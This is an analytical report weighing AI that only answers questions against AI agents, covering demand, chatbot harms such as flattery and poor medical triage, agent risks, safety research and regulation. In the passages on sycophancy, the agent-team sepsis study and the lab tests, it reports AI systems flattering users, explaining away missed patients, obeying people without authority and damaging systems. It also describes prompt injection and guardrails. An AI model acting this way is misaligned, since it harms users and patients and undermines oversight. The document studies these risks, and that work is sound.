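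Branwen expects agents to be more intelligent because they can choose what to examine, which data to collect and how long to work on a problem. For example, the Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. Branwen also gives a simple proof that agents can do at least as well as tools: an agent can always choose to only answer, so with enough training it should match any tool. This compares what the best systems could do, leaving out the cost of training them and the harm from an agent that acts when it should have only answered.

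The history of language models gives this argument mixed support. The models gained much of their general ability by predicting existing text, without taking actions. But developers have since improved them by rewarding sequences of actions that solve problems. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* links this method to a rise in the best score on a test of real software problems, from 2% to 71.7% during 2024. The case for Scientist AI is still mostly theoretical. Bengio and colleagues argue that it could design scientific experiments without this kind of training, but they haven't shown that it can match today's leading models.

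In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith also expects strong incentives to build systems that plan and understand their situation, because many valuable tasks will require these abilities or benefit greatly from them. He allows that collections of specialised systems might do most of the work instead. Rohin Shah's *Will humans build goal-directed agents?* (2019) gives the related reason that people can pursue their goals more efficiently if they don't have to direct every step. But Shah points out that only the person and the AI together need to pursue the goal, so the AI may not need goals of its own.

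Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) questions whether the incentive is strong enough to produce dangerous systems. Businesses may want AI that gets things done without wanting AI that pursues one goal consistently in every situation. The PYMNTS study fits this distinction, since most companies in it would limit agents to reading directories. Even a firm that lets an agent pay invoices presumably wants it to stop when they are paid. The growth of agents is therefore good evidence of demand for AI that acts, but much weaker evidence of demand for AI with broad goals of its own.

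The distinction may not last if firms keep delegating broader tasks. An agent told to pay an invoice has a clear stopping point, but one told to reduce a company's costs over the next year does not. Competition could push firms to give broader instructions even if they would prefer narrower ones.

### What the usage evidence supports

Counts of users and messages support the claim that most people mainly want answers. In late September 2026, only about 3% of ChatGPT's weekly users used one of OpenAI's agents. Even many messages classed as "doing" ask only for text. A system that could only return text would therefore meet most of the demand in ordinary chat.

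A system that only estimates what is true would meet less of the demand for text. A request to make an email sound friendlier has no correct answer whose probability the system could estimate. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that Scientist AI will give probabilities instead of definitive answers. Probabilities would be useful to a doctor comparing possible diagnoses, but not to someone who wants a birthday poem. In mid-2025, asking made up about half of ChatGPT messages, and that share is a more realistic upper limit for this kind of product than all requests for text.

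Even that half is demand for current chatbots, which developers train partly to please users. People might like a more honest system less if it contradicted them or declined to answer. Usage data can't settle this, because no widely used chatbot works like Scientist AI.

Codex's share of organisations' output and Anthropic's sales suggest that agents account for more tokens and revenue than question answering does. Revenue matters more than the number of users to whether answers could sustain a developer, because training a leading model is very expensive.

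A service that only answers questions wouldn't have to earn much per user, though. With ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, it could match Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by earning about $14 a quarter from each. OpenAI earns about $8 a quarter per weekly user, including revenue from agents. Advertising might supply the rest, as it did for search engines. But advertisers pay to influence what people buy, so a developer that depended on them would have a reason to train its AI to influence people too, which would undermine the reason for building a system with no stake in the effects of its answers.

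### When one model serves both uses

Even if most people want only answers, they may still help pay for AI that acts. Anthropic uses its Opus and Sonnet models in both chat and Claude Code, so someone who subscribes to Claude only to ask questions helps pay for models that other customers use as agents. Demand for answers can't stop developers from building agents while both products use the same model.

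Under Karnofsky's separation between reporting and executing, a programmer can turn an agent into a tool by removing the instructions to execute, but another programmer can put them back. A company can prevent unwanted bookings by denying its chatbot access to a booking site, but the underlying model keeps its abilities. An employee, or a thief who copied the model, could connect it to other software.

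A tool might even recommend that its owner let it act. *Tools want to become agents* notes that when someone asks a tool for the best plan, the tool itself is one of the resources the plan can use. For example, if a shop owner asks for the cheapest way to manage stock, the honest answer could be to give the AI access to the ordering system.

A company that sold only answers could still use agents in its own research. If it didn't, it would give up a lot of help, since Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026. But agents used in research could still misbehave, however safe the company's public product was.

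To avoid these problems, developers would have to train a model differently, as Bengio and colleagues propose, rather than just remove the tools from an existing one. Even then, they say their safety result doesn't prevent people from using the predictor inside an agent. Their approach might offer an agent built around a component with no hidden goals, which would be an improvement, but the system would still act.

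### When answers require actions and change behaviour

Good answers often take several steps. In one week of June 2026, ChatGPT called a tool in more than a fifth of its turns. Someone who asks which insurer paid flood claims fastest last year needs a system that can search, open several reports and compare their figures. These actions may change nothing outside the conversation, but the system still has to decide what to look for next.

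Scientist AI would leave this work to separate code that people can audit, according to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). LawZero is the non-profit Bengio founded to develop the system. The predictor would also serve as a guardrail by estimating the odds of a specified harm with and without the release of an answer. The system would withhold the answer if releasing it would raise those odds by more than a set factor.

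This design makes the system's actions easier to inspect, but the safety result covers only the predictor. The more an answer depends on the surrounding code, the less of the product the result covers. Auditors could easily check code that always runs one search and summarises the first five pages, but code that spent an hour deciding which leads to follow would be much harder to check and would be close to an agent.

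Answers also have effects because people act on them. Branwen observes that Google Maps changes traffic when drivers follow its directions, and can make congestion worse. A forecast can also help cause the event it predicts. Suppose an AI system publishes the chance that a bank will fail. If it gives a 5% chance, depositors may leave their money in the bank, which then has about a 5% chance of failing. If it gives a 90% chance, depositors may rush to withdraw their money, making failure about 90% likely. Both forecasts would be accurate, so requiring accuracy doesn't determine which one the system should publish.

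In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for a prediction about a world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no influence. The system then can't steer events through its forecast, but depositors get a forecast for a world in which nobody has read it. The 2026 paper proposes that the surrounding code choose between self-consistent forecasts using explicit criteria. People could inspect the criteria, but whoever wrote them would still decide how the system affects the bank.

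### Selling checks on agents

LawZero's first product may not be a chatbot. In July, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported that LawZero had about 40 staff and hadn't settled on a final product. Its immediate aim was a guardrail that could be attached to other companies' models, and it might later build a rival to ChatGPT or Claude. Bengio has since told CBS News that LawZero has moved to shorter-term goals (*“We're racing towards huge dangers,” AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*). It now wants to demonstrate a way of training AI that doesn't encourage cheating and concealment.

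Demand for such a product would come from firms that use agents, and it would grow as they delegated more. EY's survey suggests that many firms need it, since they often doubted their agents' reliability and lacked live monitoring. These firms could therefore be the best customers for AI that doesn't act.

The market may be too small to pay for a leading model. Patriquin quotes a forecast that worldwide sales of products for AI trust, risk and security management will reach $21 billion in 2035. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in one quarter of 2026. The forecast also covers many products unrelated to Scientist AI.

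A guardrail could also be expensive to develop. Bengio told The Guardian, in remarks carried by TRT World, that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He expected to need donors, governments or AI companies to fund training it at the scale of the leading models.

For now, governments and donors, rather than demand for answers, are sustaining work on AI that does not act. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany to expand its research team, secure its own computing in Canada and open an office in Berlin. Nvidia had already donated computing to it in July. The government funding is much larger than the $30 million that TRT World reported earlier, but it is less than a twentieth of the $5 billion that Anthropic spent on short-term computing in the third quarter.

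### Rules, liability and specialised markets

Bengio accepts that developers have strong reasons to prefer agents. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that he thinks most leading laboratories keep building them because of pressure for quick profits and lower costs. Governments could change those incentives by restricting what agents may do or by making companies pay for the damage they cause. Branwen agrees that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, but expects the commercial pressure to continue.

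Making developers liable for their agents' mistakes wouldn't necessarily lead people to choose AI that only answers questions. In the insurance example from the previous section, uncaught mistakes cost the buyer an average of $70 per purchase. If the agent's developer had to cover that loss, it could add $70 to the price, and delegating would cost the buyer the same overall. The developer would also have more reason to reduce errors, and if the developer succeeded, delegating would become more attractive.

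Liability would do more to discourage agents when the damage falls on outsiders. Suppose a firm's agent disrupts another company's website while collecting prices. If neither the firm nor the agent's developer has to pay, both can ignore the damage. Making one of them pay would give it a reason to use a system that only reads and reports, or to buy a guardrail. Insurers could have a similar effect. Patriquin reports that major insurers have been reluctant to cover AI-related losses, which makes agents riskier for firms that can't absorb a large loss.

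Science and medicine may offer a better market for AI that only answers, because speed often matters less there. A trading firm loses money if a person takes a second to approve an order, but a scientist can spend a week reviewing a proposed compound without much delaying a drug that needs years of trials. LawZero (2025) named scientific research and drug discovery as possible uses for Scientist AI when it announced a grant from the Gates Foundation.

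This advantage doesn't extend to all of science. In AI research, experiments run on computers, so an agent can design one, run it and start the next without waiting for a person. That may be why AI companies' researchers use agents so heavily. Tool AI has better prospects where the physical work is slow, a professional must approve the decision anyway, and customers will pay a lot for a well-founded probability.

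### Evidence that could settle the question

Current sales figures can't show whether a developer could sustain itself by selling only answers, because most of them combine chat with agents or come from models used for both. The results below would be more informative.

| Evidence | Result that would favour AI that only answers | Result that would favour agents |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' profits from chat and agents, reported separately | Profits from chat could pay for training the next leading model | Chat needs profits from agents to pay for it |
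| Sales of an answer-only model trained without rewards for its effects on the world | Customers keep paying when rivals include agents at a similar price | Customers leave once they can get both together |
| Blind comparisons of answers to hard questions | The answer-only model is about as accurate | Models trained to act give clearly better answers |
| Sales of guardrails that don't act | Firms pay enough to keep the guardrail as capable as the agents | Firms rely on the agent makers' own monitoring |

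The blind comparisons would be the best test of Branwen's claim that agents are more intelligent. If models trained to act gave much better answers, even people who don't want to delegate anything would have a reason to choose them. If the answers were about equally good, the outcome would depend more on how much people would pay to have work done for them.

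## The harms of answering and the harms of acting

How people use AI affects safety partly through exposure, because a fault in something people do a billion times a day can hurt more of them than the same fault in something rare. A rough estimate of the harm to expect from any kind of use is

expected harm = *N* × *p* × *s*

where *N* is the number of uses, *p* is the chance that a single use causes harm, and *s* is how bad that harm is. Question answering has a much larger *N* than agent use if one counts people or messages, but agents may have a larger *p* or *s*.

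The formula works best for harms that happen often enough to count. If a catastrophe has never happened, there is no record from which to estimate *p*, and if the guess is off by a factor of 100, so is the answer. Harms that build up slowly are also easy to miss. Several hundred flattering replies could change how someone treats their friends, even though any one of them may have no measurable effect. The people harmed may also not be users. If a clinic's agent leaks patient records, the patients suffer but aren't counted among the agent's users.

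### Distress and emotional reliance

The largest published estimates of risk in chat come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reports the share of weekly users who show signs of a crisis or of unhealthy attachment. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). The last column applies the same shares to today's 1.2 billion weekly users.

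| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Users in October 2025 | Users at 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The last column assumes that the shares haven't changed in a year. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, gives no newer figures. The rows shouldn't be added up, because one person can show several signs.

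False alarms can outnumber real cases at such low rates. Suppose a detector finds every affected user but wrongly flags one in 1,000 unaffected users. If it flags 0.15% of all users, only about 0.05% of users are affected, and two-thirds of the flags are wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch most real cases. Clinicians who judged the model's replies in such conversations agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

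These figures measure exposure, not harm. Many people who tell ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts had them before they opened it, and a good reply may lead some of them to seek help. The harm depends on how often a reply makes things worse. If that happened to one in 100 of the 1.8 million users with signs of suicidal planning, it would affect 18,000 people a week, but nobody has published the real proportion. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, in which 91% of the updated model's replies met the company's standard, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary use.

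Average rates also don't show who is most exposed. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had sought emotional support, coping advice or similar help from it. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. So the people a bad reply could hurt most are more likely than others to ask for this kind of help.

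### Flattery and persuasion

The evidence on cause and effect is better for flattery, because researchers can randomly assign people to different chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a chatbot that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the agreeable chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they didn't spend less time with others.

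An effect of a fifth of a point is too small to show in any single conversation. It could still matter if it grows over years or applies to a large part of ChatGPT's users, but three weeks is too short to tell. Market pressure may not correct it. When 500 people in another of the studies tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to keep using the flattering one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood.

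Two further experiments, with 1,604 participants in total, suggest that flattery affects judgement as well as mood. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), some participants read replies to invented disputes and others discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Flattery weakened participants' prosocial intentions and made them more dependent on the AI. Warning people may not help much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed what people thought of a flattering chatbot but not how far it swayed them.

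The evidence that chatbots make people lonely is weaker. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week randomised trial by Fang and colleagues, in which the type of chatbot use assigned to participants had no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

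Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar problems in 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude. They used a model to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over a personal decision. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. At a rate just below that, 100 million conversations a day would include tens of thousands with this problem. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe problems more often than to others, so a developer that trains its model on such ratings could make these problems worse.

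Some of these users had stopped making decisions themselves. They asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner, sent its words nearly unchanged and came back for the next message. Some later regretted it. Claude was still only answering questions, but a person who sends whatever it writes provides little more oversight than an agent's user would.

Chatbots can also change the minds of people who didn't come for advice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a political position, discussed it in writing with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. AI moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes.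 In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

The advantage seems to come from how much information AI can supply. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters coached on how to beat it.

Persuasion isn't harmful in itself, and a donation to a children's charity is presumably a good result, but the same ability would help a swindler or a dishonest campaign. An election won that way affects everyone who lives under the result, including people who have never used a chatbot. Like the oracles that influence people through their forecasts, these systems affected the world only by writing.

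### Medical advice

More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI figures in The Independent's *Over 40 million are using ChatGPT for health advice, report finds*. Many of these answers affect what people do next. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used chatbots for health information in the past year, and 41% of those users said a major reason was to decide whether to see a health care provider.

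Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well chatbots help people make medical decisions, with 1,298 participants in the UK. Each participant read one of ten medical scenarios and decided what might be wrong and whether to stay at home, call an ambulance or do something in between. Some used one of three chatbots, and the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

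On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, and people without an assigned chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. Part of the problem was that users left out important information, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described nearly the same symptoms of a bleed around the brain, one was rightly told to get emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

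The groups did about equally well at deciding what to do, which matters more than naming the condition. The trial therefore gives little reason to think these chatbots led to worse decisions than people would have made anyway. But the models it used, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now old.

Newer systems have been tested mostly without real users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's health product on 60 cases written by doctors, each in 16 versions. The product recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but advised too little urgency in 52% of emergencies, for example telling patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see someone within a day or two. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates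 of this error for high-risk breathing problems: 8% for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. The cases differ too much to say how far the technology improved between the two studies.

The exposure formula shows why even the lowest of these rates matters. Suppose one in 1,000 of the 40 million people who ask each day has an emergency. That is 40,000 people. At an 8% error rate, 3,200 of them would get advice that is not urgent enough, and at 52%, 20,800 would. The advice would harm fewer people than this, because some would ignore it and others would have stayed at home anyway.

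### Help with dangerous laboratory work

An answer can also contribute to a catastrophe if it teaches someone to do something they couldn't do before. Biology is the most studied case. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks resembling steps in making a virus (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). All could use the internet, and about half could also use leading AI models with some of their safety filters turned off.

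Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group, and the difference was not significant. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model. Handling cells seems easier to learn from a video than from a description.

The trial is weak evidence that AI gives no help, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

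AI helps novices much more with work on a computer than with lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The difference suggests that physical skill was still a barrier in mid-2025, though today's models are far more capable than the ones Hong and colleagues tested. Nearly everyone who asks a chatbot about viruses is harmless, and the expected harm depends almost entirely on a few people whom usage data can't identify.

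### What acting adds

The most expensive recent incident involving an AI tool is the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026), the attackers spent months on the operation. They tricked an employee into running malicious software during a fake job interview, then used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two more engineers' machines. Nine days later they took the money. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denies it.

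AI may have played only a small part. HeadTopics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* notes that Binance hasn't explained what the tool was or how the attackers used it, so outsiders can't tell whether it acted as an agent. Fake interviews and stolen credentials don't require AI. Counting the whole $6.3 billion as harm from agents would be a mistake. The net loss is also smaller, since Binance froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026).

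The theft illustrates the danger of giving any tool access to important systems. An agent that can change files or run programs on colleagues' computers gives an intruder the same permissions, while a chatbot that knows nothing about the company's network is of little use to one. Attackers don't always need to break in, because an agent that reads emails and web pages may treat a stranger's text as instructions from its user.

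Access is one of several things that make an agent's mistakes different from a chatbot's. An agent's mistakes can also take effect before anyone checks, as when it deletes the wrong folder. Errors are also more likely in longer runs. If one step in 1,000 goes wrong, a run of 500 steps has about a 39% chance of containing at least one error, although a good agent will catch some of its own. And a firm can run hundreds of copies of an agent, so a single flaw may appear in all of them on the same day. Chatbots share this last problem, since an update that makes ChatGPT more flattering reaches every user at once.

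Controlled tests show that destructive actions happen, but not how often. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Shapira and colleagues spent several weeks trying to make autonomous agents misbehave in a live laboratory. The agents obeyed people who had no authority over them and damaged the systems they ran on.

### Why teams of agents check less

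The exposure formula treats *p* as fixed, but the chance of harm can depend on how many agents share a job. Srinivasan and colleagues compared one agent with a team of nine (a project manager and eight programmers), all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

The agents were asked for software that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no software could do both. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide whether to miss more cases or spend more money.

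Teams tended to miss more cases than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and no more than five points for two less capable models. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

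Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. A programmer agent would finish its own part and never run the whole program on real data. If it noticed that the program was missing sick patients, it was more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job. Differences in whether anyone tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. This explanation fits the news task less well, because there these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models.

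The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. Making the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, and neither did giving them a group chat. This fits the explanation, since these measures left nobody clearly responsible.

The study covers only Claude models and deliberately set safety against cost, so the gaps may be smaller in ordinary work. It also treats the single agent's choice as the right one, although a hospital with little money might reasonably choose differently. Still, a developer that tests a single agent but sells teams of agents could badly underestimate *p*.

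### Which harms people hear about

The public record doesn't reliably show whether AI causes harm more often by answering or by acting. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes how a few alarming stories dominate what people know about chatbots and mental health, while the companies disclose little. Lawsuits reveal more detail, but mostly about deaths and other extreme cases. Someone who spends a week in bed after bad advice is unlikely to sue, and may never realize the advice was the cause.

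Agent failures usually happen inside firms, which have logs showing what went wrong but good reasons not to publish them. Nearly every organisation in EY's survey reported at least one agent problem or near miss in the past year. A theft of $6.3 billion is impossible to hide, but very few of the cases in the survey can have reached the news.

Any incident database that relies on press reports and court cases will therefore contain too many dramatic harms from both answers and actions and too few mild ones. It will probably also miss a larger share of the harms from agents. Even with a complete list of incidents, researchers could not compare the risk of asking with the risk of delegating unless they also knew how many times people did each. They would also have to decide how to classify borderline cases, such as those of the users who sent Claude's messages word for word.

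### A worked comparison

Suppose that chat often causes a mild harm, such as wrong advice that wastes $20, and agents very rarely cause a severe one, such as a failure that costs a hospital group $1 billion. The numbers below are invented so that the total harm from each is equal.

| | Chat | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per week | 1 billion | 20 million |
| Chance of harm per use | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
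| Cost of each harm | $20 | $1 billion |
| Expected harm per week | $20 million | $20 million |

People use chat 50 times as often as agents, but each use of an agent carries 50 times the expected harm, $1 compared with $0.02 for chat. If people moved 20 million uses a week from chat to agents, the weekly harm from chat would fall by $400,000 and the weekly harm from agents would rise by $20 million.

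| Change | Chat, per week | Agents, per week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $20 million | $40 million |
| Agent use doubles | $20 million | $40 million | $60 million |
| Chat's error rate halves | $10 million | $20 million | $30 million |
| Both | $10 million | $40 million | $50 million |
| Agent use doubles, but each use is a third as likely to cause harm | $20 million | $13 million | $33 million |

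Agents become the larger source of harm if their use doubles or if chat's error rate halves, but total harm rises in the first case and falls in the second. The last row shows that agent use can grow without making agents the larger source of harm if their safety improves faster than their use grows.

The rate of harm would also be easier to measure for chat than for agents. Chat would cause a million small harms a week, so a modest survey could estimate the rate. Agents would cause about one disaster a year, and about one year in three would have none. Even after a year without a disaster, the true rate could be nearly three times the assumed one, because a rate that high would still produce such a year about 5% of the time. The expected harm from agents could then be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly $60 million a week.

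Adding up dollars also hides who bears the loss. Fifty million people who each waste $20 lose as much in total as the hospital group does. Those people will barely notice, but the hospitals may have to close, and patients would then have to go elsewhere even if they had never used an agent.

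## Where safety research and oversight effort should go

The best way to divide AI safety researchers between chat and agents depends on how much harm each causes, what researchers are already studying, and how much harm another year of work on each could prevent. Even if chat and agents caused equal harm, assigning half the researchers to each might not be best.

### What researchers study now

Published counts of safety research group papers by topic or method, not by whether the AI system answers questions or acts. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI that five leading companies and six US universities published between January 2020 and March 2025, and classed 1,178 as work on safety or reliability. The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models, mostly before release.

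Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for risks that arise once people use a system, such as misinformation, persuasion and errors in medicine or finance. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities' matched. Six company papers and 16 university papers dealt with effects on behaviour, and none covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

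These figures probably understate how much work has been done. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, and this one ended before most of the flattery experiments described in the last section. Companies also do a lot of work that they don't publish. For example, the search found only four papers on moderation and filtering, although large chatbots depend on both.

*Whose Safety?* (2026), a newer count, shows that work on attacking, defending and constraining models grew from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, while work on understanding models fell from 56% to 33%. The paper links this shift to the spread of chat models. Work in its "agent foundations" category almost disappeared, but that category is a branch of theory, so the decline isn't evidence that researchers are neglecting products like Codex. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that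 change themselves as they work, draws on 683 publications, a large literature for one kind of agent even though some are background works or blog posts.

Much less is public about the agents people can buy. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 agents, and found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries. Only four agents had safety documents of their own, and 25 had no published results from internal safety tests. Agents sold to businesses had the largest share of missing entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for agents in chat products. Developers may have run tests without publishing the results, and their index stops at the end of 2025.

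The largest AI companies publish more, but outside checks on them are limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from its models' misalignment was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or training. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it removed nothing.

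A conclusion that risk is low because models have limited ability may not hold for long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was based on much more access, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also argues that, for the kinds of misalignment it considers most relevant here, the company's own use of AI is more likely to cause catastrophic harm than customers' use. Statistics on customers therefore leave out what may be the most dangerous use of agents.

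### Rules for chatbots and for agents

California's governor approved SB 243, a companion chatbot law that is one of the first of its kind, in October 2025, according to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025). It took effect on January 1, 2026. Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect* (2026) says that earlier laws mostly required businesses to tell customers they were talking to a machine. SB 243 adds duties on safety, governance and reporting. Operators must have procedures to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must give minors extra protection, according to AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*.

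People injured by a violation of the law can sue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention begin on July 1, 2027 (Digital Policy Alert). The law focuses on severe, visible harms and would do little for an adult whose friendships slowly suffer because a chatbot always agrees with them.

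The main US guidance written for agents is still voluntary. In February 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, began an initiative to promote industry standards, open protocols and research on agent security, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). On October 16, NIST and two security agencies published ten practices for handling incidents while developers train or test agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) reports that the agencies define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight.

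That definition leaves out prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that an agent treats as an instruction. If planted text on a web page causes an agent to send its owner's files to a stranger, the agencies count the action as instructed. A register of control incidents would therefore miss one of the best-documented weaknesses of browser agents.

Eleven days later, NIST published ten principles for identifying agents and controlling their access. A firm that followed them could trace each agent to whoever launched it, withdraw its access at any time, and read a record of its actions that the agent can't alter. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) adds that today's technology doesn't fully meet every principle, and that a practical guide is still to come.

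In January 2026, Singapore published guidance advising firms that deploy agents to limit what the agents can access and to choose the points at which a person must approve an action (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that an update in May added advice on teams of agents. It also suggests monitoring how often reviewers overrule an agent and how long they take, which could help identify a reviewer who approves 500 refunds in a row at two seconds each, probably without reading them.

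California's chatbot rules are narrow, but people can enforce them in court. The American and Singaporean guidance on agents covers much more, but firms can ignore it unless some other law applies.

### Dividing 100 researchers

Suppose a funder has 100 researchers to divide between chat and agents. The table shows how three measures would divide them, using figures from earlier sections. The harm figures come from the invented example in the last section, in which chat and agents each cause $20 million of expected harm a week.

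| Measure | Researchers on chat | Researchers on agents |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users, ChatGPT and OpenAI's agents | 97 | 3 |
| Output tokens, the same products (rough estimate) | 55 to 78 | 22 to 45 |
| Output tokens, OpenAI's organisational customers only | 37 | 63 |
| Expected harm, invented example | 50 | 50 |
| Expected harm if agent disasters are three times as likely | 25 | 75 |

Counts of users and tokens don't measure how bad each harm is. An agent that writes ten times as much code isn't necessarily ten times as dangerous. Expected harm is the best of the three metrics, but the last two rows show how much its result depends on a number that nobody can measure.

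Even with perfect estimates of harm, a funder would need to know what an additional researcher could achieve. Suppose that doubling the research on agents would prevent 20% of their harm, and doubling the research on chat would prevent 10%. If 80 researchers now work on agents and 20 on chat, the gains are:

| | Agents | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers needed to double the effort | 80 | 20 |
| Harm prevented per week | $4 million | $2 million |
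| Harm prevented per added researcher | $50,000 | $100,000 |

In this example, the next researcher should work on chat, even though agents' problems are easier to solve and both cause the same total harm. If every further doubling brought the same gain, the best long-run split would be about 67 researchers on agents and 33 on chat.

Nobody knows the real percentages, but there is some evidence on who else will pay for the work. Firms that use agents want them to be reliable, and more than half in EY's survey named reliability or judgement as a main barrier. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to reduce ordinary agent errors, but less reason to reduce flattery, which many users prefer, or damage to people who aren't their customers. Governments and charities can probably do more good by working on those two problems than by paying for improvements that developers would make anyway.

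### Why the future mix matters

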